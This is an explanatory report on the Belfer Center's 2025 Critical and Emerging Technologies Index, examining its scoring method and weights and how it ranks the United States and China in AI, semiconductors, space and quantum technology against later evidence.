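# The Belfer Center's Critical and Emerging Technologies Index (2025)

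## What the index measures and how it calculates a score

The Critical and Emerging Technologies Index ranks 25 countries by their strength in artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology, and gives each a score out of 100. The United States comes first and China second. The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School, published the index on 5 June 2025. Eric Rosenbach made it with nine co-authors, most of them recent Harvard graduates or research assistants at the centre. Rosenbach was chief of staff of the US Department of Defense from 2015 to 2017 and now directs the centre's programme on defence and emerging technology.

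The index is meant to allow comparison across fields. Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* that headlines make sweeping claims about who leads in technology, while few data sets cover several fields at once. They point to three earlier efforts: Stanford University's AI Index, the Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index, and the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The tracker also supplies the new index with counts of research papers in all five fields.

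The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* consists of a written report and an online dashboard. Readers can use sliders on the dashboard to change how much each field, and each dimension within a field, counts towards the total, but they can't change the underlying figures or the choice of what to count. Rosenbach and colleagues call their default weights provisional and describe the result as a framework for comparison, not a conclusive ranking.

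### Power and the choice of five sectors

Rosenbach and colleagues define power as a nation's ability "to achieve its national interests through the control of resources, material, and ideas". Technological power is a narrower concept, the capacity to harness innovation and use new technologies to bring about change in the world. Neither can be measured directly, so the team counted money, papers, patents, staff, satellites, factories, laws and memberships as proxies.

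Because the index is about national power, it counts funding in absolute dollars and not as a share of national income, so the size of a country's economy matters a great deal. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* (2025), a set of companion reports on individual countries, puts German spending on research and development at 3.13% of GDP in 2022, close to the 3.59% in the United States, but the United States spent much more in dollars. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge in an endnote that inventing a technology, applying it and spreading it through an economy are different things, but they don't treat the distinction fully. Most of what they count relates to invention and capacity.

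The five fields, which the index calls sectors, follow a list of critical and emerging technologies that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy updated in 2024. Australia, China, Japan, NATO and others have published similar lists. The team also chose these five because progress in one speeds up progress in the others, as when AI models predict protein structures for drug research, and because all five affect national security. The index may once have included more fields, since the Belfer Center's report on Italy has a section on financial technology, which the published index does not score.

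### From raw figures to a pillar score

The index scores a country on eight to ten pillars in each sector. Some pillars recur across most sectors: Economic Resources, Human Capital, Security, Regulatory, and Global Player, which covers a country's part in international bodies and agreements. Others belong to one sector, such as Domestic Launch Capability in space. Each pillar is based on one or more sub-metrics, which are raw quantities such as the number of publications or satellites. Pillars with the same name can use different sub-metrics in different sectors. In biotechnology, for example, Human Capital covers company employees and research papers, while in quantum technology it covers start-ups and university research groups.

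Rosenbach and colleagues count 48 pillars in total, but the tables in their annex list 44: eight for AI, nine each for biotechnology and semiconductors, ten for space and eight for quantum. The weights in each table add up to 100%, so the mistake appears to be in the description, not the calculations.

The index uses more than 3,375 data points, about 135 for each country, from international organizations, government documents, academic literature and industry databases. The scores mostly describe 2023, although the report's text discusses events up to May 2025. Where no 2023 figure existed, the team used the latest one it could find, so the biosecurity scores rely on an index from 2021.

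Some figures are not publicly available. The team estimated these with regression imputation, a statistical method that predicts a missing number from things known about every country. It used the characteristics with the most explanatory power, such as GDP, GDP per capita and population. The result is roughly the value expected for a country of that size and wealth, so it can be far from the true value for a country that concentrates its effort on one technology or neglects it.

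In several cases the team used other methods. It derived a range for public biotechnology funding in Brazil, Iran and Ukraine from each country's other scores, and specialists at the Belfer Center then adjusted the result using their knowledge of national budgets. It estimated North Korea's space budget as a percentage of military spending. It recorded zeros in quantum technology for some countries that publish little about their funding, and Rosenbach and colleagues concede that these zeros reflect secrecy more than inactivity.

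Many of the indicators correlate strongly with GDP per capita, as Rosenbach and colleagues note. They reply that the correlation reflects a real link between economic strength and technological capability, and that they chose indicators to capture distinct dimensions. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a weighted sum counts much the same strength twice when two pillars rise and fall together, and using GDP to fill gaps in the data can only strengthen the correlation.

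Papers, dollars and satellites have no common unit, so the next step puts every sub-metric on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalized score = (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The country with the lowest figure in the sector gets 0, the country with the highest gets 1, and the others fall between them in proportion. The index uses only quantities for which a higher figure counts as better. In the space sector, these include anti-satellite systems, directed-energy weapons and jammers. Counting them this way makes sense in a measure of power, though it would be odd in a measure of public benefit.

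Rosenbach and colleagues work through an invented country's score for Human Capital in biotechnology. The calculation has four steps:

1. The country has an average of 150 high-quality publications across five research fields. The real range runs from 0 to 2,374.1, so its normalized score is 150 ÷ 2,374.1, or about 0.063.
2. It has 10,000 employees in the top 2,500 pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms. The range runs from 0 to 814,408, which gives 10,000 ÷ 814,408, or about 0.012.
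3. The average of the two is about 0.038.
4. The best average that any country achieves is 0.93. Dividing by it stretches the scale back to a maximum of 1 and gives a pillar score of about 0.041.

(A top average below 1 means that no country leads on both counts.)

Every score is relative to the other countries in the sample. If the country with 814,408 employees doubled its workforce, its own score would remain 1, the maximum, but the invented country's employee score would drop from 0.012 to 0.006 even if that country lost no jobs. Because a leader's further progress lowers the other countries' scores, a country's score can fall from one edition to the next even if the country has improved. A score of 100 would mean first place on every pillar, regardless of how advanced the technology itself is.

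The scale is also linear, so when one or two countries are far ahead, the rest score very low. A country with 10,000 employees, for example, gets barely 1% of the available mark. Other sub-metrics have a yes-or-no answer, so every country with a national space law gets the full mark. Accordingly, Rosenbach and colleagues find little variation among countries in the pillars for space regulation and international engagement.

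### From pillar scores to a total

A country's sector score is the sum of its pillar scores, each multiplied by its weight and by 100. The team based the weights on evidence, academic literature, data quality and, where possible, talks with experts, but gives no formula for them. Pillars for money and skilled people generally get large weights. The Global Player and Regulatory pillars are each weighted 2.5% in four of the five sectors.

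Even a pillar with so little weight can matter for low-ranked countries. In the annex's AI example, a hypothetical country scores between 0.02 and 0.07 on seven pillars and 0.54 on Global Player, which covers participation in international summits and agreements. Global Player contributes 1.35 of the country's 6.10 points for the sector, more than a fifth.

The composite score, a country's overall result, repeats the operation one level up. Each sector score is multiplied by its sector weight, and the five products are summed. Rosenbach and colleagues again use an invented country:

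| Sector | Sector score | Sector weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 8.20 | 35% | 2.87 |
| AI | 3.75 | 25% | 0.94 |
| Biotechnology | 5.00 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Space | 4.50 | 15% | 0.68 |
| Quantum | 3.70 | 5% | 0.19 |
| Composite score | | | 5.67 |

Half of this country's total comes from chips, partly because chips are its best sector and partly because they weigh the most.

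### Where the sector weights come from

The team used a formula to set the sector weights. It named six criteria, gave each a weight, and rated every sector from 1 to 5 on each. One criterion, systemic leverage, is the degree to which a sector enables advances in others. Another, dual-use potential, refers to defence applications. A third, time to maturity, is rated high for a technology that already delivers results or soon will.

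| Criterion and its weight | Semiconductors | AI | Biotechnology | Space | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical significance, 30% | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic leverage, 25% | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GDP contribution, 15% | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Dual-use potential, 10% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Supply-chain risk, 10% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Time to maturity, 10% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
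| Raw sum | 5.00 | 3.65 | 3.20 | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| Share of 15.15 | 33.0% | 24.1% | 21.1% | 15.2% | 6.6% |
| Sector weight | 35% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The raw sum for AI, for example, is 4 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.10 = 3.65. The five raw sums total 15.15, and each sector's share is its raw sum divided by that total. Rosenbach and colleagues print quantum's share as 6.8%, but 1.00 ÷ 15.15 is 6.6%. The error is harmless because both figures become 5% when rounded to the nearest multiple of five.

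The precision of the scores depends on ratings that are themselves judgements. Semiconductors get 5 on every criterion and quantum gets 1, the widest gap the method allows. Some of the ratings in between are hard to reconcile with the report's own text. Space gets 2 for dual-use potential, yet Rosenbach and colleagues describe the US military as heavily reliant on satellites. AI gets 2 for maturity, lower than biotechnology, although they call it a foundational capability that is spreading through all of society.

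The final weights match the shares rounded to the nearest 5%, and this rounding raises the weight of chips from five times that of quantum to seven times. Chips also came close to getting 30% instead of 35%. If the team had given AI a 5 for maturity, the chip share would have been 32.4%, which rounds to 30%.

### The ranking and the Europe entry

With these weights, the United States ranks first and China second, and Rosenbach and colleagues find that no other country rivals either. The United States leads in all five sectors, by the smallest margin in biotechnology. Japan is third among countries, and the rest of the top ten are South Korea, the United Kingdom, Germany, Taiwan, France, India and Russia. Places 11 to 18 go to Canada, Australia, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Singapore, Brazil and Israel. The last seven are the United Arab Emirates, New Zealand, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Iran,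 Ukraine and North Korea. The sample has no African country and only Brazil from South and Central America, but the team hopes to add others in later editions.

The index also has a 26th entry, Europe, which combines France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Its total score is roughly half that of the United States and two-thirds that of China. Most sub-metrics are absolute counts, so the team adds up the seven countries' figures. It averages proportions, such as the countries' shares of top publications in semiconductors, which can make Europe's Human Capital score lower than the sum of its members' scores.

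How much this entry means is debatable. It leaves out a good deal of the continent. Rosenbach and colleagues name the Swiss company Novartis among Europe's biotechnology giants, but Switzerland is not in the index. Turkey qualifies as a NATO member, but *US, China and Europe*, an article by Rosenbach and Giannone for the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, lists the same bloc without it. More important, the sum combines seven national budgets and research systems as though one government ran them. The team acknowledges this and says Europe would need deeper market integration and closer political coordination to turn its combined strength into power.

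A country's rank can also differ between accounts because some include Europe as an entry. Europe is third, so including it moves every country from Japan down one place lower. The Belfer Center's country reports include Europe and rank Japan 4th, South Korea 5th, Germany 7th and Italy 14th. The French report ranks France 9th "among the 25 countries", although France is 8th when only countries are counted. India is 9th among countries but 10th in StudyIQ's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index, India's Rank*, which includes Europe. The French report also gives France two ranks in quantum technology, 7th and 6th, probably with and without Europe.

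In their text, Rosenbach and colleagues give the overall result as a ranking and as ratios, without composite scores. GS Times' *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, a summary on an Indian exam-preparation site, gives India a score of 15.2. If that is right, a country can rank in the top ten with about 15 points out of 100. A linear scale produces such low scores when two countries are far ahead of the rest.

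### Space and quantum technology

The United States ranks first in space, followed by China, Russia, Europe and India. Rosenbach and colleagues credit the American lead largely to private companies and their partnerships with government, and trace much of Russia's strength to Soviet-era systems. The launch scores combine a country's successful launches in 2023, with a multiplier if it has its own launch site, and the total number of objects it has put into space. Australia and Ukraine had a site but no launches that year, so the team gave them an average number of launches instead of zero. South Korea, which built its own three-stage rocket, ranks 13th. In its report on the country, the Belfer Center argues that such a broad indicator may miss differences in national capability.

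Quantum technology uses the behaviour of matter at atomic scale for computing, communication and sensing. The United States leads, followed by China and Europe, but China has a substantial edge in sensing and communication. The United Kingdom, Germany, Canada, France and Japan each have about half the strength of the two leaders. The funding figures are rough. The index prorates a $15.3 billion Chinese programme for 2021–2025 to about $9 billion for 2021–2023, and it estimates spending by Alphabet, IBM and Intel from third-party figures for the cost of building and running quantum computers. Errors in these figures can have little effect on the overall ranking, because a perfect quantum score adds only five points to a country's total.

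## How the index ranks the United States and China in AI

The index ranks the United States clearly first in AI, with China and Europe roughly tied behind it. Rosenbach and colleagues find the United States strongest in funding, computing power and algorithms, and China strongest in data and human capital. China has far more AI funding than Europe, but the two are about equal in computing power and algorithms.

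These labels are broader than what the pillars measure. The table lists the eight AI pillars and shows the full calculation for the annex's invented country. More than a fifth of that country's total comes from the Global Player pillar.

| Pillar | Weight | What the index counts | Example score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Resources | 20% | Private funding for AI | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Human Capital | 20% | AI publications | 0.07 | 1.40 |
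| Algorithms | 15% | Notable machine-learning models | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Computing Power | 15% | Supercomputers on the TOP500 list | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Data | 15% | Internet users, and broadband per head | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy of Top Models | 10% | Win rates on HELM Lite, a set of tests for language models | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Global Player | 2.5% | Part in AI summits, safety declarations and international initiatives | 0.54 | 1.35 |
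| Regulatory | 2.5% | AI laws passed from 2016 to 2023 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Sector score | 100% | | | 6.10 |

This country gets more than twice as many points from diplomacy as from private funding, and almost as many as from research. The order of the lower-ranked countries may depend partly on summit attendance, because many countries can sign the same declaration but few come close to the leader in money or supercomputers. Attendance hardly affects the order at the top, since the diplomacy pillar adds at most 2.5 points.

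The leader on each pillar gets full marks, so the United States gets 60 points for leading in funding, algorithms, computing power and model accuracy. China gets 35 points for leading in talent and data, so the accuracy of its score depends heavily on whether publications and internet use are good stand-ins for them.

### Funding and China's state-guided funds

The funding pillar counts venture capital invested in AI in 2023. In China, private investment is hard to separate from government-guided funds. Public bodies normally steer these funds, but outside investors provide part of the money, and some of those investors are state-owned companies. Leaving the funds out would understate Chinese investment.

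Rosenbach and colleagues therefore took the figure for Chinese venture capital in AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and added $2.16 billion, the total for guided funds in 2023. Economists who study the funds gave them that number by email. The annex describes no similar addition for any other country.

The team considered three alternatives to the OECD data. CB Insights, a data company, included only closed deals and left out debt, buyouts and government funding that did not buy equity. PitchBook, another data company, probably underestimated Chinese funding too, though by less. Stanford University's AI Index did not track guided funds.

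The adjustment makes little difference to the ranking. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. On the Belfer Center's linear scale, China would get about 0.9 of the 20 points for funding with those amounts. Another $2.16 billion would add 0.15 points.

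Venture capital figures also exclude what large companies spend from their own budgets. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025. Counting this money would leave the American lead intact, but it might change the position of smaller countries more. Rosenbach and colleagues give the example of the United Arab Emirates, which has little measured venture capital for AI but controls substantial computing power through the company G42.

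### Publications as talent, internet users as data

China's lead in AI human capital is based on research papers. The index refers to a "sheer volume of skilled personnel", but the team did not count personnel in AI. Rosenbach and colleagues concede that papers vary widely in impact and do not fully capture practical expertise, and that breakthroughs increasingly happen in start-ups and corporate laboratories. Corporate laboratories now disclose less of their work. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 index, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

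China still leads on papers, with 23.2% of the world's AI publications according to The Next Web (2026), but TIME credits the United States with the larger share of top AI talent. Recorded Future (2025), a security company whose analysis the index cites, also concludes that the international talent pool probably favours the United States, although the country's advantage in attracting immigrants is declining. The Next Web reports that the flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. If the team had been able to count leading researchers, China might well have lost first place on this pillar and some of its 20 points.

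The Data pillar is an even weaker proxy. It combines the number of internet users with broadband subscriptions per 100 people, and neither figure measures the text, images and code that developers use to train models. People who are online do produce data, but developers can also train on material from other countries, and having data at home does not guarantee permission to use it. The pillar does not lower scores for privacy restrictions, even though Rosenbach and colleagues observe that European Union privacy rules complicate large-scale training despite Europe's large amounts of raw data.

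The index also does not account for distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. TIME suggests that this may partly explain why Chinese models are competitive. Rosenbach and colleagues expect China's advantages in data and human capital to help it close the gap in AI. Their figures show that China publishes many papers and has many people online, which is weak evidence for that forecast.

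### How close Chinese models have come

Two pillars, which together carry a quarter of the weight, measure the models themselves. Algorithms counts notable models, using Stanford's 2024 AI Index. Accuracy of Top Models aggregates the mean win rates of each country's top models. A model's mean win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which it scores better than another model across many tests. Rosenbach and colleagues attribute the American lead in accuracy partly to the large number of accurate American models, so the number of models affects both pillars. They place France and China after the United States on accuracy, "albeit at a considerable distance".

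That distance is now much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares models by their ratings on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer. In March 2026 the top-rated American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI describes this gap of 39 points, or 2.7%, as effectively closed.

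The percentage is hard to interpret because Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the differences are meaningful. Under the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means the stronger model would win about 56% of the votes. In February 2025 the gap was only five points, with DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400 and OpenAI's o1 at 1,405. Chinese models had nearly caught up on this measure four months before the Belfer Center published its index. Rosenbach and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the American lead was vulnerable, but the index's scores, based mainly on 2023 data, could not reflect it.

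Arena ratings can also mislead. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can test several versions of a model privately and that a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Other comparisons show a clearer American lead. Brookings finds American models ahead in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long autonomous tasks, and puts the Chinese lag at several months or more. TIME cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag averages seven months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, is more favourable to China and rates it level with a group of countries it calls the G7+.

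All of these estimates are compatible with the United States in first place. The index's tie between China and Europe has held up least well, at least for models. In Stanford HAI's March 2026 figures, the French company Mistral had 1,416 points, behind DeepSeek at 1,424, Alibaba at 1,449 and ByteDance. China also had the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), GLM-5, which had 1,454 points, 49 behind Claude Opus 4.6.

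The gap in notable models has narrowed too. Fudan University puts the American total for 2025 at 50, and *US Leads China by 2.7%*, a news summary of the same Stanford report, puts China's at 30. With those totals, China would earn about nine of the 15 points for algorithms. Rosenbach and colleagues wrote that the United States "dominates" in this pillar.

### Supercomputers and AI data centres

The index counts how many supercomputers each country has on TOP500, a regularly updated list of the world's 500 fastest, so a machine near the bottom adds as much as the one in first place. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this count measures neither a country's total computing resources nor its capacity for AI in particular. They would have preferred estimates of total compute, or of compute in large clusters, but found that most of these cover only the United States and China.

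The list is also incomplete. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, and Chinese centres submitted few new ones in the years before the index appeared, so a low Chinese count can reflect a decision not to report. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that in 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres but 633 large data centres, which gives an idea of how much computing takes place outside the supercomputing centres. It also cites a government project's target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations per second) for the whole country in 2025. A national total does not show what the machines are used for, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government lacks the information it would need to track how China uses its compute.

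Researchers at Epoch AI have tried to fill part of this gap with satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye examined a data center site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They found four buildings with enough cooling equipment to house AI chips. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were likely to be there, assuming four months between sale and installation.

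For the three buildings already in operation, the result was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. To compare them with American chips, Cottier and Bye converted them into H100 equivalents, the H100 being a widely used Nvidia chip. One 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so Horinger has the computing capacity of roughly 81,000 H100s. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

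The estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Electricity explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but 7% of its computing capacity, so Colossus 2 has about two and a half times as much computing capacity per megawatt.

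One site cannot stand for a country, but the national figures are not much better for China. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. They also cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 each, all of them together would equal about 690,000 H100s, or some 60% of Colossus 2. (Chinese companies also have other chips, including American ones, so this is not China's total.)

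The gap between the largest sites is likely to widen. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about 1.7 times its size in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, the record would grow about sixfold over the same period.

This evidence strongly supports the index's conclusion that the United States dominates in computing power, even though the TOP500 count was a poor way to reach it. The evidence does not test the claim that China and Europe are about equal.

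RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which the index cites, offers an explanation for how Chinese developers stay so close to American ones with so much less compute. Export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than they affect any single training run, so a Chinese company can still gather enough chips for one competitive model. The American advantage lies in total compute, which also determines how many users a country's companies can serve.

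Chinese companies are working on that shortage. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, to answer users' requests rather than train models. Chinese companies can also reach users through American equipment. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the chips and cloud services that give the United States its advantage also help Chinese models spread. An index that assigns every machine to one country would credit that computing power to the United States even when the machines run Chinese models.

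## How the index ranks the United States and China in semiconductors

The index ranks the United States first in semiconductors, ahead of China. Rosenbach and colleagues conclude that no country controls the whole supply chain for advanced chips. Semiconductors count for 35% of the composite score, more than any other sector.

Making a chip involves several industries. Designers plan a circuit that can contain billions of transistors, using electronic design automation (EDA) software. They often license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core IP, from other companies. A factory called a fab then builds the circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers, a step known as fabrication. The fab buys its machines from equipment makers, and its wafers, gases and chemicals from materials suppliers. Finally, other plants cut up the wafers, test the chips and package them.

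The index relies mainly on estimates of each region's share of these steps by Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024) in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. They wrote the report for the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip companies' trade body. In 2022 American companies held 51% of the design market and 47% of the equipment market, while Chinese companies held about 6% and at most 3%. China has 24% of the world's fabrication capacity, and the United States has 10%. China and Taiwan together have nearly 60% of the capacity for assembly, testing and packaging.

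In the index, the United States leads in design and is strong in equipment, but lags in fabrication. China leads in economic resources, fabrication capacity, and assembly and testing, but is weak in equipment. Rosenbach and colleagues also find China weak in wafers and specialized materials, despite its large lead in mining and refining the raw inputs. Varadarajan and colleagues, by contrast, name China among the leaders in materials, along with Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

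### The nine pillars and their weights

The report's chapter on semiconductors refers to eight pillars but lists nine, and the annex lists the same nine. The last column of the table shows how many of the composite score's 100 points depend on each pillar.

| Pillar | Weight | What the index counts | Composite points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Design and Tools | 32.5% | Market shares in three kinds of chip, EDA and core IP | 11.4 |
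| Economic Resources | 20% | Public funding and industry revenue | 7.0 |
| Human Capital | 20% | Share of top research papers, and patents | 7.0 |
| Manufacturing and Fabrication | 10% | Share of fabrication capacity | 3.5 |
| Equipment | 7.5% | Share of the equipment market | 2.6 |
| Assembly and Testing | 2.5% | Share of assembly, testing and packaging capacity | 0.9 |
| Specialized Materials and Wafers | 2.5% | Market shares in wafers, materials and critical subsystems | 0.9 |
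| Global Player | 2.5% | Membership of chip alliances, and part in RISC-V, an open standard for chip design | 0.9 |
| Regulatory | 2.5% | Whether the country has a national chip policy | 0.9 |

Market share in design is worth 11.4 points, more than twice as much as the whole quantum sector. Fabrication is worth 3.5 points, less than a third as much as design, although Rosenbach and colleagues call both critical bottlenecks.

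The annex doesn't justify these weights, but they are close to the distribution of value in the industry. Five of the pillars correspond to steps in the supply chain and together carry 55% of the weight. Design accounts for 59% of that, and Varadarajan and colleagues also put its share of value added at 59% (with EDA and core IP). The weight and value shares are 18% and 19% for fabrication, 14% and 12% for equipment, about 5% and 6% for assembly, and about 5% and 5% for materials.

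That is a sensible way to measure where the industry makes its money, but it is a less convincing measure of power, because a step that adds little value can still stop the whole chain if nobody else can do it. Rosenbach and colleagues give the example of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes 70–90% of the most advanced transistors. A war over Taiwan would therefore threaten the supply of almost every advanced chip, whoever designed it.

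Much of China's lead in economic resources comes from public money. Varadarajan and colleagues list $142 billion in Chinese state-backed equity funds for chips, against $39 billion in American grants for manufacturing. The comparison is rough because equity funds, unlike grants, buy shares, and because the United States also offers chipmakers a 25% tax credit.

### Swapping the weights of design and fabrication

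The American lead depends heavily on the index weighting design much more than fabrication. The following calculation illustrates this but is not a result from the index. It divides each country's published market share by the leader's, which assumes that the lowest country's share is zero.

In design, the United States leads with 51% and gets 1.00, while China gets 6 ÷ 51, or about 0.12. In fabrication, China leads with 24% and gets 1.00, while the United States gets 10 ÷ 24, or about 0.42. Multiplying by the weights gives points in the semiconductor sector:

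| | United States | China | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design at 32.5% | 32.5 | 3.8 | US, 28.7 |
| Fabrication at 10% | 4.2 | 10.0 | China, 5.8 |
| Both, with the index's weights | 36.7 | 13.8 | US, 22.8 |
| Design at 10% | 10.0 | 1.2 | US, 8.8 |
| Fabrication at 32.5% | 13.5 | 32.5 | China, 19.0 |
| Both, with the weights swapped | 23.5 | 33.7 | China, 10.1 |

(The leads come from unrounded figures. The index's real design scores will differ somewhat, because it combines five separate market shares, including one for memory chips, where South Korea leads.)

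The swap turns an American lead of about 23 points into a Chinese lead of about 10. It could well put China first in the sector, since China also leads in economic resources and the American advantage in equipment adds at most 7.5 points. A large American lead in human capital could still prevent that.

The swap moves the composite score 11.5 points in China's favour, which is probably not enough to put China ahead overall. China's total is roughly three-quarters of the American total, based on how each compares with Europe's. If the American total is near 80, where the axis of the report's chart ends, the gap is about 20 points and the swap would close more than half of it.

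### Problems with the capacity and patent figures

The illustration treats all fabrication capacity as equal, as the index does. Chipmakers label generations of their manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Varadarajan and colleagues report that in 2022 China had 33% of the world's capacity for logic chips (which compute rather than store data) at 28 nanometres or larger, but only 6% at 10 to 22 nanometres. Below 10 nanometres, Taiwan had 69% and South Korea 31%, so China and the United States had practically none.

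If the index counted only the newest of these generations, Taiwan would get full marks for fabrication, South Korea would get 0.45, and China and the United States would both get zero. Even with the weights swapped, the United States would then lead China by 8.8 points on design and fabrication combined. Ranking China first in chips therefore requires both weighting fabrication more heavily and counting old chips as equal to new ones. Old chips matter for cars and weapons, among other things, but they can't train a leading AI model. Rosenbach and colleagues hope to separate old chips from new ones in later editions.

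Another problem is deciding which country a factory belongs to. The index counts fabrication and assembly toward the country where the plant stands, but design, equipment and materials toward the country where the company has its headquarters. TSMC's new plant in Arizona therefore adds to American fabrication. Rosenbach and colleagues see arguments for and against this. In a war, an American president could at least secure the output of a plant on American soil. But TSMC's most valuable asset is its know-how, most of which stays in Taiwan, and since February 2025 the Taiwanese government has had to approve the company's overseas joint ventures.

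Whether chipmaking capacity is counted by location or by company headquarters will matter more over time. Varadarajan and colleagues expect the United States to have nearly 30% of the capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres by 2032, partly because Taiwanese and South Korean companies are building there. Counting by headquarters also affects chip design. India has nearly 20% of the world's chip design engineers, but many work for American or European companies, so the index counts what they design as American or European.

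Singapore gets no score for fabrication, even though its fabs account for roughly 10% of world chip exports by value. Varadarajan and colleagues include it in a group of "other" countries, which together have 7% of capacity. To split up Europe's share, Rosenbach's team added up the revenues of the chip companies in each country. That method failed for Singapore because its fabs belong to foreign companies, such as Micron and GlobalFoundries, that don't publish their capital spending there. The method also makes the fabrication scores of some European countries depend partly on where companies have their headquarters, despite the rule about location. Even the entire 7% would add only about one point to Singapore's composite score, though that could matter to a country in 16th place.

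The patent figures have a similar weakness. They count the semiconductor patents filed in a country, wherever the filers came from. A Japanese company that applies for a patent in China therefore adds to China's human capital score, which favours countries with markets large enough for foreign companies to want protection there. The team considered OECD data that assign patents to the inventor's country of residence, but those figures ended in 2020.

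Most of these choices raise China's score, but secrecy lowers it by an unknown amount. Rosenbach and colleagues warn that American export controls give Chinese companies a reason to play down their progress, since a visible success may bring new restrictions.

### Export controls, Nvidia and Applied Materials

In October 2022 the United States began imposing broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China. It could do this because of its strengths in design and equipment, which the index measures, and because Japan and the Netherlands, which also make essential machines, cooperated. The controls also have a cost for American companies, and Rosenbach and colleagues compare Nvidia, which designs AI chips, with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking tools.

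Between November 2024 and January 2025, Nvidia's data centre revenue was 93% higher than a year earlier, while revenue at the toolmaker Applied Materials grew by 7%. Demand for AI chips more than made up for the sales that design companies lost in China. Toolmakers didn't see a similar boom because fabs buy machines much less often than data centres buy chips.

However, the controls may have had a higher direct cost for Nvidia than for Applied Materials. In April 2025 the US government required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion, about 4.2% of its annual revenue. Applied Materials estimated that controls from the end of the Biden administration would cost it $400 million, or roughly 1.5%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Nvidia's was a charge in its accounts and Applied Materials' was an estimate of lost sales. But they show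 that a company can lose a lot to export controls and still grow quickly.

Rosenbach and colleagues also cite reports from October 2024 that Huawei got around the controls by obtaining restricted chips from TSMC through another Chinese design company.

### American rules and Chinese AI chips in late 2026

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, based on three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the department's export control agency, pressed staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip faster. The H200 is more powerful than Nvidia's H20.

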